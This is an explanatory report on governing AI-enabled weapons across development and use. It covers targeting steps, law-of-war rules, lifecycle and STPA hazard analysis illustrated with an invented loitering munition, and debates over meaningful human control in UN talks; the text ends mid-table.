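# Systems-Level Governance of AI-Enabled Weapons

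## What AI-enabled weapons are and how targets are chosen

An AI-enabled weapon is one that relies on machine learning somewhere in the targeting process, whether or not a person approves each attack. In machine learning, the method behind most current artificial intelligence, a program derives its rules from large numbers of examples instead of having engineers write them. The targeting process starts with a commander's aim, continues through finding, identifying and attacking a target, and ends with assessing the result. Systems-level governance tries to control these weapons through everything that shapes their use, not just through the person who approves an attack. It covers data, design, testing, fielding (making a weapon available to military units), targeting and review after use.

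This report takes its definition of AI-enabled weapons from *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (2023), by the legal scholar Mitt Regan and the philosopher Jovana Davidovic. They count a weapon as AI-enabled if it uses machine learning for tasks such as recognising objects, identifying targets or supporting decisions. They focus on targeting because they think interactions between people and machines at those stages most affect how a war goes and how its rules are broken. Even when a person makes the final decision, they may rely on information that software assembled several steps earlier.

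A companion report, BABL AI and the Stockdale Center's *AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* (2023), defines AI-enabled weapons more loosely as any weapons that use machine learning to function. Read literally, that would include a missile that uses machine learning only for navigation. Tying the definition to targeting excludes such a missile, along with software that predicts when an aircraft needs repair. It also gives researchers a process to map. *Ethical Risk Management for AI-Enabled Weapons*, a project at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), maps the tasks in each part of the targeting process and each stage of an algorithm's life. This lays the groundwork for treating development and use as two connected systems.

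### Weapon types and where they overlap

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A well-known example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a small aircraft that carries an explosive charge and circles in search of a target. According to Enemark's *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, the Harpy surveys a large area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then crashes into the source. It needs no link to an operator, but it cannot exceed a set flight time or leave set boundaries.

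The crew of a remotely piloted drone, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, chooses the target and releases the weapon from a ground station. Software may handle navigation or landing. Enemark sees no serious ethical concern in this so long as people perform the "critical" functions of selecting a target and firing at it.

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who makes the decision. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), Israel's Gospel system does this by processing drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to locate and evaluate buildings, tunnels and other infrastructure as possible targets. Israel says that a human operator must approve any destructive action.

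None of these types corresponds exactly to the presence of machine learning. A landmine selects and attacks its victim without a computer. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) treats the Harpy, deployed in the late 1980s, as a conventional autonomous weapon with simple and predictable tracking functions. Enemark attributes the Harpy's targeting to "AI", which shows how loosely people use the word. Gospel fires nothing but clearly falls within Regan and Davidovic's definition.

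| System | Machine learning in targeting | Selects and attacks without further human action |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | No | Yes |
| Harpy | No, on the account of Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Yes |
| Reaper whose crew read the video unaided | No | No |
| Reaper whose video passes through trained recognition software | Yes | No |
| Gospel | Yes | No |
| Cheongeom anti-tank missile | Yes | Possibly, in an emergency mode |

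The Cheongeom, a missile made by the South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace, is hard to classify. Its algorithm can reportedly lock on to a fixed target without the operator in an emergency. If the operator had already chosen that target, the software is only tracking it. If the missile finds a target by itself, it is acting as an autonomous weapon.

Wood and colleagues would object to grouping all these systems under one heading. They want the term "AI" dropped from such debates as far as possible, because a criticism of one system often doesn't apply to another. People may be tempted to hand off a grave judgement to target-recommendation software, for example, while the concern with a self-guiding missile is mainly whether it works reliably. This is a good reason to name the system when discussing a particular risk, but a weaker reason to give up the broad category, since a recommendation and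 a missile can be part of the same attack.

### What official definitions take in

Governments have mostly defined autonomy rather than AI, and their wording determines which weapons a rule would cover. Since 2012 the United States has used a broad definition, covering systems that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The British definition that Enemark criticises was much stricter. It required a system that could understand the broader purpose behind its orders and decide how to act on them without needing human supervision. The Harpy does not meet that standard, and probably no weapon now in service does. The UK Ministry of Defence could therefore state that it neither operated nor planned to develop lethal autonomous weapons while committing itself to very little. Simmons-Edler and colleagues make the same criticism of definitions that require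 a machine to be capable of exceeding human expectations. They also record the opposite criticism, that the American wording is broad enough to include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, defines autonomous weapons broadly. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) covers mines, some loitering munitions and the close-in guns that defend ships, whether or not they use AI. It excludes weapons that only lock on to a target already chosen, and leaves decision-support systems to be addressed separately. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, counts decision-support software as an AI-enabled weapon system and warns that developers are fielding it outside normal engineering discipline. A treaty that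 used the ICRC's definition could therefore cover the Harpy, a loitering munition, but not Gospel, a decision-support system.

A group of government experts has been drafting a description of lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. An earlier draft described systems that can "select and engage" a target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists the proposal to add "identify" among the most debated issues of the September 2025 session. By December, the group's *Rolling Text* (2025) read "identify, select, and engage". Adding a verb with "and" narrows the class, because a weapon must now do all three things to fall within it. Under the same draft, a system still counts even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

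In September 2026 the group's chair told delegates, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that the description applies to a system based on what it can do, regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. A drone that can finish an attack on its own would therefore count even if its pilots normally stay in control. The chair also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group. If personnel tell a weapon to attack tanks and it determines which ones, it falls within the description. A weapon confined to a particular formation that personnel have picked out themselves may fall outside it.

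### The steps from aim to assessment

Armed forces divide the targeting process in different ways, and the steps overlap and repeat. The process usually begins with a commander's aim, such as stopping an enemy brigade from crossing a river, and limits on what units may attack. Decision-support systems can assemble a picture of the battlefield and rank courses of action. Militaries have had such tools since the 1970s. Early ones used decision trees that experts built by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from data. Suppliers now also advertise large language models for drafting briefings.

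The next step is finding targets. Satellites, drones, radars and intercepted calls produce more material than analysts can review. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a product of the American company Palantir, in which vision models detect and track vehicles, structures and changes in terrain while other models search text for hostile actors and locations. Operators can set rules that trigger an alert. A narrower tool from the firm Primer filters radio audio, translates Russian speech into English and summarises it.

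After detecting a vehicle or a voice, the software tries to identify whose it is by comparing what the sensors picked up with examples it has learned. Clearview AI, which has offered its face-recognition service to Ukraine, claims to hold 2 billion images from Russian social media. Face-recognition software may confuse two people, and may perform worse on some ethnic groups than others. Speech software may mistake a harmless local expression for a threat.

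Analysts then nominate targets and rank them. Israel's Lavender system does this when the targets are people. According to Wood and colleagues, it combines patterns of phone calls, messaging data, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. Because the score is inferred from behaviour, a civilian whose life produces similar data can also receive a high score.

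Planners match each target with a weapon, a time and an angle of attack, and estimate the harm to nearby civilians. Software can also produce this estimate, but Enemark stresses that people need time to check it. A person with authority then approves or refuses the strike. For an autonomous weapon, this approval comes when the weapon is activated or earlier, before anyone knows exactly what it will hit.

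AI can guide a weapon over the final stretch of an attack. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones sells a "Last Mile" module that it says keeps a drone on target after jamming has cut the link to its pilot. According to its publicity, the Cheongeom was trained on more than 800,000 image frames, which Wood and colleagues convert into less than ten hours of film. The conversion is a little unfair, since well-chosen stills vary far more than consecutive frames, but it is right to ask what those images covered.

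In the last step, people, or software analyzing new imagery, assess whether the strike succeeded and what else it damaged. A mistaken report that the target survived can lead to a second strike on the same place.

An error in one of these steps carries into the later ones. Suppose a vision model labels a bus as a troop carrier. The ranking software places it high on the list, and a planner chooses a weapon suited to troop carriers. The officer who approves the strike sees a label, a score and a plan that all agree, because the score and the plan are based on the same wrong label.

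### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to an attack whatever technology the attacker uses. Much of what follows depends on three of its rules.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A target's status can change. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight gains protection at once. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, but a bus becomes one only through use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is carrying civilians again by the time the strike arrives. A sensor that matches shapes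 would not detect the change. The ICRC therefore wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature and to prohibit their use against people.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on a comparison of the dead on each side. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but the rule sets no fixed ratio of harm to advantage and, as Enemark argues, no common unit exists for weighing a human life against a military objective. Somebody therefore has to judge whether the expected harm would be excessive.

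Precautions in attack are duties of care that accompany the other two rules. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Enemark points out that the Harpy, for example, apparently does not call off its dive when people come close to the radar. The radar is still a lawful target, but the balance between civilian harm and military advantage has changed, and there may be no one able to stop the attack.

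The ICRC concludes that because the user of an autonomous weapon cannot judge each strike as it happens, the user must judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and period in which it is active. This conclusion rests on the ICRC's view that an attack begins when the weapon is activated, though the ICRC acknowledges that opinions differ on this. In practice, the conclusion requires tight limits on place, time and target type. The case for these limits does not depend entirely on when an attack begins, since a commander who cannot foresee the possible strikes can hardly verify their targets.

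### Use in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented autonomous weapons are defensive and often involve no machine learning. In a position paper first published in October 2025, the ICRC writes that autonomous weapons are typically used against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and nearly always with a human supervisor. It gives no counts, and it says mines are an exception because armies have used them far less carefully. It also sees these limits loosening as militaries use AI in targeting, develop swarms and widen the range of targets.

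Decision-support systems are almost certainly in service. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, using public information for 2019 to 2024, list the American Project Maven and Israel's Lavender as deployed. Wood and colleagues, writing in February 2026, note that the US Army recently received two Titan vehicles, Palantir trucks that carry AI targeting equipment. How well these tools perform is less clear, because what outsiders know of Lavender comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, and much of what circulates about Palantir's products repeats the company's marketing.

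There is less evidence about AI's role in the attack itself. Russia has used the Lancet loitering munition widely in Ukraine, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues list its AI-based targeting only as reported. They call a weapon "deployed" if forces have it in the field, which does not establish that its learned targeting functions chose anything in combat. In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told *New Scientist* that drones with no human oversight had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, but the claim remains unproven. Anews noted in November 2026 that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a given attack. Footage of the strike may not show this either if the drone can switch between a pilot's control and its own.

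## Governing development and use as two connected systems

Two groups shape what an AI-enabled weapon does. Engineers, testers and officials produce it, often over several years, and military units then use it in conditions that its makers could only partly foresee. The framework that Regan and Davidovic helped develop treats each group's work as a system with its own goal.

Georgetown Law's Center on National Security divides the framework into a development system and a use system. The development system ends with fielding, and its goal is to deliver a weapon "capable of being used ethically" in the conditions its developers anticipate. The use system is a targeting process that ends with the use of the weapon, and its goal is to ensure that units use the weapon ethically. People and AI work together on tasks in both systems, and the framework concerns how human intentions and values can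 guide that work.

The development goal applies only under the conditions the developers planned for. A weapon can meet it and still do great harm if it was designed for open country and a unit uses it in a city. Careful soldiers can do little about a weapon that misidentifies ambulances as troop carriers. Many failures will involve both development and use, because the developers described the weapon's limits too vaguely or the unit never received the description.

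Georgetown's outline does not list the tasks in each system. The project team plans to map them with people from industry, government and international organisations. PRIO is running a similar project from January 2025 to June 2028, led by Davidovic and the PRIO researcher Greg Reichberg and funded by the Research Council of Norway. PRIO plans to produce a map of the tasks and risk-assessment tools for contractors, procurement teams, investors and users. Davidovic is also chief ethics officer at BABL AI, which PRIO describes as a consultancy for algorithm auditing and risk assessment. For now, the framework is a proposal about where to look for risks. Neither project's description includes evidence that militaries following the framework harm fewer civilians.

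### An invented weapon

The Dunlin, an invented weapon, is a loitering munition that can circle for 40 minutes. Its vision model is trained to recognise rocket launchers mounted on lorries. Tally, also invented, helps the unit decide where to send the Dunlin. It combines drone video, radar tracks of rockets in flight and intercepted radio traffic, then ranks the places where a launcher may be.

A targeting officer picks a place from Tally's list and draws a search box around it, two kilometres on each side. A commander approves the search and an operator launches the Dunlin. Inside the box, the Dunlin attacks the first vehicle that its recogniser scores above a set threshold, without further human approval. The operator can call off the attack while the radio link holds. The manufacturer tested the Dunlin in summer, in daylight and over open farmland. Its operational envelope covers only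 those conditions, and only launches no more than 15 minutes after the last sighting of the target.

The Dunlin is an autonomous weapon and Tally is a decision-support system. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) compares these two types by how much of the targeting cycle each covers. It also sets out three options for how states could handle decision-support systems: add them to existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. The third option could leave the same gap as the ICRC's definition, with new rules for the Dunlin and none for Tally.

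### Tasks, people and machines in each system

Georgetown's outline leaves room for different lists of tasks. For the Dunlin and Tally, one plausible list looks like this.

| System | Task | Main people | How people and software share the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Set requirements | Military planners, officials, lawyers | People decide what the weapon is for and which errors they will tolerate, sometimes with the help of simulations |
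| Development | Gather and label data | Contractors, intelligence analysts | Software suggests a label for each image and people correct it |
| Development | Build and combine the parts | Engineers at several firms | Engineers choose the score at which the recogniser reports a launcher |
| Development | Design displays and controls | Designers, experienced operators | Designers decide what Tally shows and how an operator stops a Dunlin |
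| Development | Test and review | Testers, operators, lawyers | Software runs simulated flights and people judge whether the results are good enough |
| Development | Approve fielding | A senior official | The official relies on summaries of tests, which software may have compiled |
| Use | Set aims and limits | Commander, legal adviser | People write the limits and enter some of them into the software |
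| Use | Train the crew | Instructors, operators | Operators practise with the software and learn when to doubt it |
| Use | Find and rank targets | Analysts | Tally ranks candidates, and analysts accept, reorder or reject them |
| Use | Plan and approve | Targeting officer, commander, legal adviser | The officer draws the box, partly from Tally's data, and the commander approves it |
| Use | Launch and supervise | Operator | The Dunlin picks the vehicle while the operator watches and can stop it |
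| Use | Assess the result | Analysts, commander | Software compares images from before and after, and people decide whether to attack again |

Georgetown's use system ends with the use of the weapon, so on a strict reading, assessing the result comes after both the development and use systems have finished. It still makes sense to include this task because the unit's analysts are often the first to learn what the weapon hit.

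It is also hard to say which person or machine selected the target. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that military doctrine treats selection as a process in which people narrow a pool of candidates in stages. Here, Tally reduces a province full of vehicles to perhaps 30 places, the targeting officer reduces those to one box, and the Dunlin picks a vehicle inside it. A rule that a human must "select the target" would need to specify which of these steps counts as selection.

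Small choices during development can determine what happens when a weapon is used. Suppose officials require the recogniser to find 95 of every 100 launchers but set no limit on how often it may mistake other vehicles for launchers. Engineers meet the requirement by lowering the threshold. Their training images include few crane lorries, which look much like launchers from above, and none appears during the farmland tests. Two years later, a unit sends a Dunlin to a box that contains a building site. The Dunlin could mistake a crane lorry there for a launcher, even though the operator was not careless and the engineers delivered what the contract required.

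### What information has to cross between them

Developers know things that a unit can't safely discover for itself. The unit needs the operational envelope and the reason for each limit in it. An operator may treat a ban on use in snow differently depending on whether the weapon failed in snow or was never tested there. The unit also needs error rates for each setting, a list of objects the weapon is known to misidentify, such as crane lorries, and a plain explanation of what a score of 0.9 means. It has to know what the Dunlin does when it loses its radio link.

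BABL AI and the Stockdale Center point out that testers and operators need different kinds of explanation. Testers are trying to establish the limits of dependable performance. Operators have to judge how far to rely on a particular output, perhaps within seconds, and a technical account of how the model works won't help them much.

Units, in turn, know how the weapon behaves in war. They should report the conditions they met, the recommendations they rejected and why, mistaken identifications, enemy decoys and any workarounds crews have adopted. BABL AI and the Stockdale Center suggest that weapons could also record data about their own decisions. They also describe shadow testing, in which software selects actions but cannot carry them out. On a training flight, for example, a Dunlin could log every vehicle it would have attacked.

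This flow of information is likely to be patchy. A Dunlin destroys itself when it attacks, so its data survdives only if it transmits them first, and jamming may prevent that. If analysts see only burning wreckage on a video, they may mistake a crane lorry for a launcher and report a success. Engineers who then retrain the recogniser on that report will make the error worse.

Developers often assemble AI-enabled weapons from parts supplied by many private firms, which makes it harder to connect development and use. The firm that supplies the recognition software may be a subcontractor with no clearance to read reports from the front, or may not know which weapons contain its product. Someone in the defence ministry therefore has to report each fault to every firm that can fix it, and each software change to every unit it affects.

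### Deciding what counts as the weapon

Before testers can approve a weapon, they have to decide what counts as part of it. This is fairly easy with a rifle, but BABL AI and the Stockdale Center explain why it is harder with a weapon that uses machine learning. They describe the problem as finding the appropriate unit of analysis.

Several weapons may use the same algorithm. An object recogniser might help a tank steer round obstacles, or help a crew tell weapons from harmless objects. A mistake that sends the tank on a detour could, in the other role, lead to a bystander's death. Algorithms also feed one another, as when a recogniser passes its labels to decision-support software that proposes courses of action to a commander. Performance also depends on the user, because people with different training will interpret the same display differently. If a model keeps learning in the field, each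 update may in effect create a new weapon.

Testing Tally and the Dunlin separately would not reveal whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose the firm that made the Dunlin's recogniser has sold the same model to the makers of Tally. Tally marks a crane lorry as a launcher, the Dunlin flies there, and its recogniser makes the same mistake. The crew may take this as independent confirmation. If two models each mistook one crane lorry in 20 for a launcher, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about the same lorry only once in 400 cases. With the same model in both systems, the figure could be close to one in 20.

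Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, however. Three versions of the recogniser, two versions of Tally, two levels of operator training and four kinds of terrain make 48 combinations. BABL AI and the Stockdale Center propose clear rules on which changes require testers to repeat which tests, so that a small change does not restart the whole process. For the Dunlin, a retrained recogniser would require new tests of the munition and of Tally, while a new battery might require only a check on flight time. To apply such rules, somebody has to keep an accurate register of every product that contains the recogniser.

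How much of the system to test depends on the decision. Tests of a single component are cheap and catch faults early. But a decision to field the Dunlin should rest on tests with Tally and ordinary crews, because that is the combination units will use in war.

### Looking for hazards in the control structure

Safety engineers can use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for dangerous combinations of decisions that a list of tasks does not reveal. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the method for complex systems. She argues that accidents can happen even when every part works as specified, because the parts interact in unplanned ways. STPA therefore treats safety as a problem of control, not only of preventing breakdowns.

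The STPA Handbook (2018), by Leveson and the engineer John Thomas, divides the method into four steps:

1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. They draw the control structure. Each controller, whether a person or a piece of software, gives commands to something below it and receives feedback in return. Each also has a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls.
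3. They go through every command and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. They work out why a controller might act in that way, and what would prevent it.

For the Dunlin, the loss is the death of civilians, including those killed by a launcher that nobody stopped. The hazards are that the Dunlin attacks something other than a launcher, attacks a launcher with civilians close by, or does not attack a launcher that is firing on a town.

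The programme office, the ministry team that manages the weapon, is at the top of the control structure. It approves versions of the recogniser and sets the envelope. The commander gives permission to search a box, the operator launches the Dunlin or calls it off, and the Dunlin's software controls its flight and warhead. Tally appears in the diagram as a source of feedback to the officers because it gives no orders. Its errors matter because they leave a commander with a false picture of the ground.

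STPA recognises four kinds of unsafe control action. The table applies them to one command in each system.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Commander's permission to search a box | Programme office's approval of a recogniser version |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when safety requires it | The commander withholds permission while a launcher fires on a town | The office fails to approve a correction for the confusion with crane lorries |
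| Given when it creates a hazard | The commander permits a search across a road that farm lorries use | The office approves a version trained on summer images for a unit fighting in snow |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | Permission comes 40 minutes after the last sighting, when the launcher has gone | Approval comes before instructors have taught crews what has changed |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Permission remains in force after families begin to flee along the road | Approval of an old version remains in force after the enemy starts using decoys that fool it |

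The operator's command to call off an attack needs the same treatment. It may come too late for the Dunlin to pull out of its dive. Even a timely command may be dangerous if the Dunlin responds by crashing wherever it is, which could be over a village.

The last step is to find out why a controller would do such a thing. In this example, the commander leaves permission in force while families use the road because Tally shows her an image of an empty road. The image is 25 minutes old, but the display does not give its age. The software has ranked the target correctly from the data it had, and the operator has followed orders. The analysis therefore requires that Tally must show the age of every image and that permission must lapse after ten minutes unless the commander renews it. Engineers have to build both requirements into the products before fielding, although the danger only appears in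 use. STPA therefore complements the Georgetown framework, which separates the two systems but gives no procedure for tracing a hazard from one to the other.

STPA finds ways in which harm could happen but does not estimate how likely they are. Analysts can also miss a hazard by leaving someone out of the diagram, such as a contractor who can update Tally remotely. STPA can show that a misidentification at a certain point would be dangerous and that somebody needs to guard against it, but it cannot predict which images a recogniser will misidentify. In 2006 Steven Pereira, Grady Lee and Jeffrey Howard described using STPA on the American ballistic missile defence system, but that is little evidence of how well it works on systems that use machine learning.

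### Three other lifecycle models

Other writers divide a weapon's life into more stages. Australia presented its System of Control to the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons in 2019. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) quotes Australia's description of a system that "incrementally builds upon itself", with controls at every stage from design to use. Devitt and Copeland (2021) list its nine stages in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*.

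Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, proposes nine lifecycle stages for the United States in *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy*. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) proposes a record with 11 fields for every weapon system. It was written for a commission on military AI that the Dutch government launched, but it does not represent the commission's view.

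| Phase | Australia | Shanahan | Conn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | Legal and policy framework | Legal and ethical concerns; reasons for developing the system | Capability; intended uses; known and anticipated risks |
| Building and buying | Design and development | Research and development; procurement | Types of programming; internal and external components; design; procurement |
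| Checking | Testing, evaluation and review | TEVV | TEVV |
| Preparing people | Acceptance, training and certification; pre-deployment certification and training | Education, training and human-machine integration | Human training |
| Setting limits | Pre-deployment selection; weapon use parameters; strategic and military controls | Political, policy and strategic considerations; operational command and control | No separate field |
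| Use | Covered by the controls above | Tactical employment | Tactical deployment |
| Afterwards | After-action evaluation | Review, reuse or retirement | No separate field, though developers update the record |

Australia's model uses nested controls, which Sanders (2024) illustrates with a soldier's rifle in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*. Before the soldier fires, a government has decided to buy the rifle, testers have checked that it works, lawyers have reviewed it, instructors have trained the soldier, and commanders have set rules on when to shoot. Sanders, who served as an Australian Army legal officer, concludes that a lawful strike does not always need direct human control at the moment of impact. Whether these earlier decisions amount to meaningful human control is a separate dispute.

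She gives the example of proportionality. If a weapon can't assess the facts needed to judge proportionality, people can stop it from attacking in places where those facts matter. For instance, the Dunlin's software might reject any search box that overlaps a village on the map. This wouldn't help with a refugee camp too new to be on the map.

Sanders also offers useful criticism of the model. Much of it describes how modern militaries already buy and use weapons, which makes it familiar and easy to adopt but also means that a ministry could claim to follow it without changing anything. The model does not set the standards that a weapon must meet at each stage, and it needs a way to track how the risks accepted at different stages add up. For example, five independent faults that each affect 2 per cent of attacks would together affect nearly 10 per cent. An article on The Cove, the Australian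 Army's professional development site, gives her criticism some support. It offers draft procedures for units that use AI in targeting, on the grounds that formal doctrine does not yet provide any.

Shanahan pays more attention to the people who will use the weapon. He wants a second framework for operational and tactical commanders, since they will answer for what these systems do. He also wants developers to give human readiness the same weight as technical readiness. Human readiness means how well a system suits the people who must work with it. He argues that earlier weapons could get by with poor human readiness because people intervened enough to make up for it. The Dunlin's operator has far less room to intervene.

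His most concrete rule is that no military should use an advanced AI system for the first time in combat. Units should try it in training, exercises and wargames first, and commanders should know whether they can recall or disable it after launch. But his purpose is to help the United States adopt these weapons faster than China and Russia. One of his six priorities is to "embrace field to learn principles", which is hard to reconcile with his rule about combat unless the learning takes place in exercises. He does not explain how the two fit together, so a ministry could cite him in support of either.

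Conn and colleagues focus on individual capabilities rather than whole weapons. They argue that autonomous weapons do not form a class, because developers can add autonomous capabilities to almost any weapon. Some capabilities, such as planning a robot's path, worry few people, while others, such as using face recognition to find human targets, are deeply controversial. They therefore want a public database that describes each capability, its uses, the programming behind it and its known risks. Developers would keep the fuller 11-field record for each system, mostly in secret, and would add any new risks that arise when capabilities work together.

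Their worked example, on face recognition, shows how such a record could prompt better questions, such as whether the system can tell that a person is wounded or surrendering, and what a recognition rate of 96 per cent means. Suppose that, for the Dunlin, it means recognising 96 per cent of launchers and wrongly flagging 4 per cent of other lorries. In an area with two launchers and 100 other lorries, the Dunlin would flag about two launchers and four harmless lorries, which a buyer who saw only "96 per cent" would probably not expect.

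But a completed record does not stop anyone from fielding a bad weapon. Conn and colleagues try to attach consequences to the record through a "chain of responsibility", under which everyone who interacts with the system has a duty to take reasonable steps to ensure that their own work is safe. After an accident, investigators would examine the whole lifecycle to find who breached that duty, as they do in aviation. Aviation investigators have access to the evidence and some independence from the airline. It isn't clear who would investigate a weapon accident when the records are secret and the crash site is behind enemy lines.

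The Georgetown framework looks sparse beside these models, but unlike a list of stages, it provides a goal against which to judge each half of the work. It is weaker at the start and end of the process, where Shanahan's first stage requires a reason for building the weapon at all and Australia's final stage requires an evaluation after use. A state that adopted the Georgetown framework would do well to add both requirements.

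### When "lifecycle" means different things

All these models rely on the word "lifecycle", which their readers may understand differently. *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* describes how Dorsey, Assaad and two colleagues discovered this while preparing a joint event for a United Nations meeting. The four work in law, engineering, political theory and international relations.

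Engineers, they write, see a lifecycle as a sequence of stages that runs from planning through design and operation to decommissioning. Engineers may repeat activities within a stage, but the sequence moves forward. Lawyers, ethicists and political scientists often use the term much more loosely, to mean the continuing relations among engineers, commanders, procurement officials, legal advisers and the people the weapon affects. On that view, responsibility is not confined to one stage, and people must keep returning to it.

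The difference can leave a duty with nobody to perform it. Suppose the Dunlin's manufacturer retrains the recogniser a year after fielding. The engineers regard legal review as a stage that ended before fielding. The ministry's lawyers believe review continues throughout the lifecycle, but expect someone to tell them when it needs to resume. The unit's legal adviser assumes that any software the unit receives has passed review. All three could say in good faith that the weapon undergoes "lifecycle review", even though no lawyer has looked at the new version. Sanders fears this outcome, in which everybody treats legal compliance as someone else's problem.

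The guiding principles in CCW GGE (2022), a working paper for the international expert group on autonomous weapons, call for human responsibility "across the entire life cycle" of a weapon. States have affirmed these principles, but the phrase does not specify who has which duties.

Dorsey and colleagues want to keep both meanings and connect them through records and feedback. Documentation would begin at the planning stage, when a military asks whether it should use the system at all, and would cover intended uses, assumptions, test methods, known limits and the people accountable for each decision. Operators would help with planning, and developers would stay involved after fielding to study incidents. Any significant modification would require a new assessment. Dorsey and colleagues warn that without real powers of oversight, a lifecycle framework can become a checklist that makes harmful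 uses look responsible.

Records help only if they name people, which a method from Australia's defence science agency partly ensures. Devitt and Copeland describe its risk matrix, in which a project team lists each ethical risk, the action it will take, a timetable and the party responsible. For higher-risk programmes, the contractor must also supply a formal plan for legal and ethical assurance. The method was not official policy when they described it, and a contractor's plan does not bind the unit that later uses the weapon.

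The objection is therefore serious, and it applies to the two-system framework. A boundary at fielding even makes it easier for each side to assume that the other is responsible for what happens there. But the boundary also shows where states need to assign duties most carefully. They can attach each duty to an event and a named post instead of to a stage. For instance, when the recogniser changes, the programme manager would have to notify the reviewing lawyer and every unit that has the weapon, and no unit could launch the new version until the lawyer replied.

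Withdrawing a weapon needs the same precision. If reports suggest that Dunlins keep hitting crane lorries, one unit can stop launching them, but others will carry on. The manufacturer can offer a correction but can't order anyone to install it. The programme office may see the pattern only after months of scattered reports. Somebody must have the authority to ground every Dunlin at once and receive the reports that would justify it.

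## What meaningful human control requires

Many campaigners reject Sanders's view that a strike can be lawful without direct human control at the moment of impact. Their standard is "meaningful human control", a phrase coined in 2013 by Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons. That year Moyes called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons, and he wanted people to have meaningful control over "individual attacks". The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) points out that Moyes's group said little about what this would look like in practice.

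The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on because people without technical training could understand it, and diplomats could use it to discuss what soldiers must do without first agreeing which weapons count as autonomous. According to The Cove, 42 states backed it in a joint statement to the UN expert group in September 2025. The group had already switched to other wording by then. Wood thinks this was probably because some states found the phrase too politicised.

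### What the official wordings allow

US policy uses the term "judgment" instead of "control". Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Trained operators must also be able to understand the weapon, see its status and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

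The Cove quotes two British documents. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence rulebook from November 2024, requires "appropriate human oversight". A broader policy paper, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, keeps the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control", which the ministry is to achieve through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles for using AI in defence, revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. These principles are not limited to weapons, so they would apply to Tally as well as to the Dunlin.

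The UN expert group has rewritten its wording on human control several times. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a November 2024 draft that would have prohibited states from using autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegates whether "context-appropriate" meant that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that, for the 2026 talks, he moved the requirement from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons.

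The group's final report, adopted in September 2026, affirms that people must exercise control and judgement for a weapon's use to comply with the law. But after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, states cut references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The text is not binding, and Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes that the United States wanted flexibility on human judgement in particular. In November 2026 states gave themselves two years to draft an instrument and left its legal status open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

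| Wording | What people must do | What it may permit that others would not |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2013) | Control individual attacks | Little beyond weapons that a person directs in each attack |
| United States | Exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | An attack that nobody watches, if a commander judged it acceptable beforehand |
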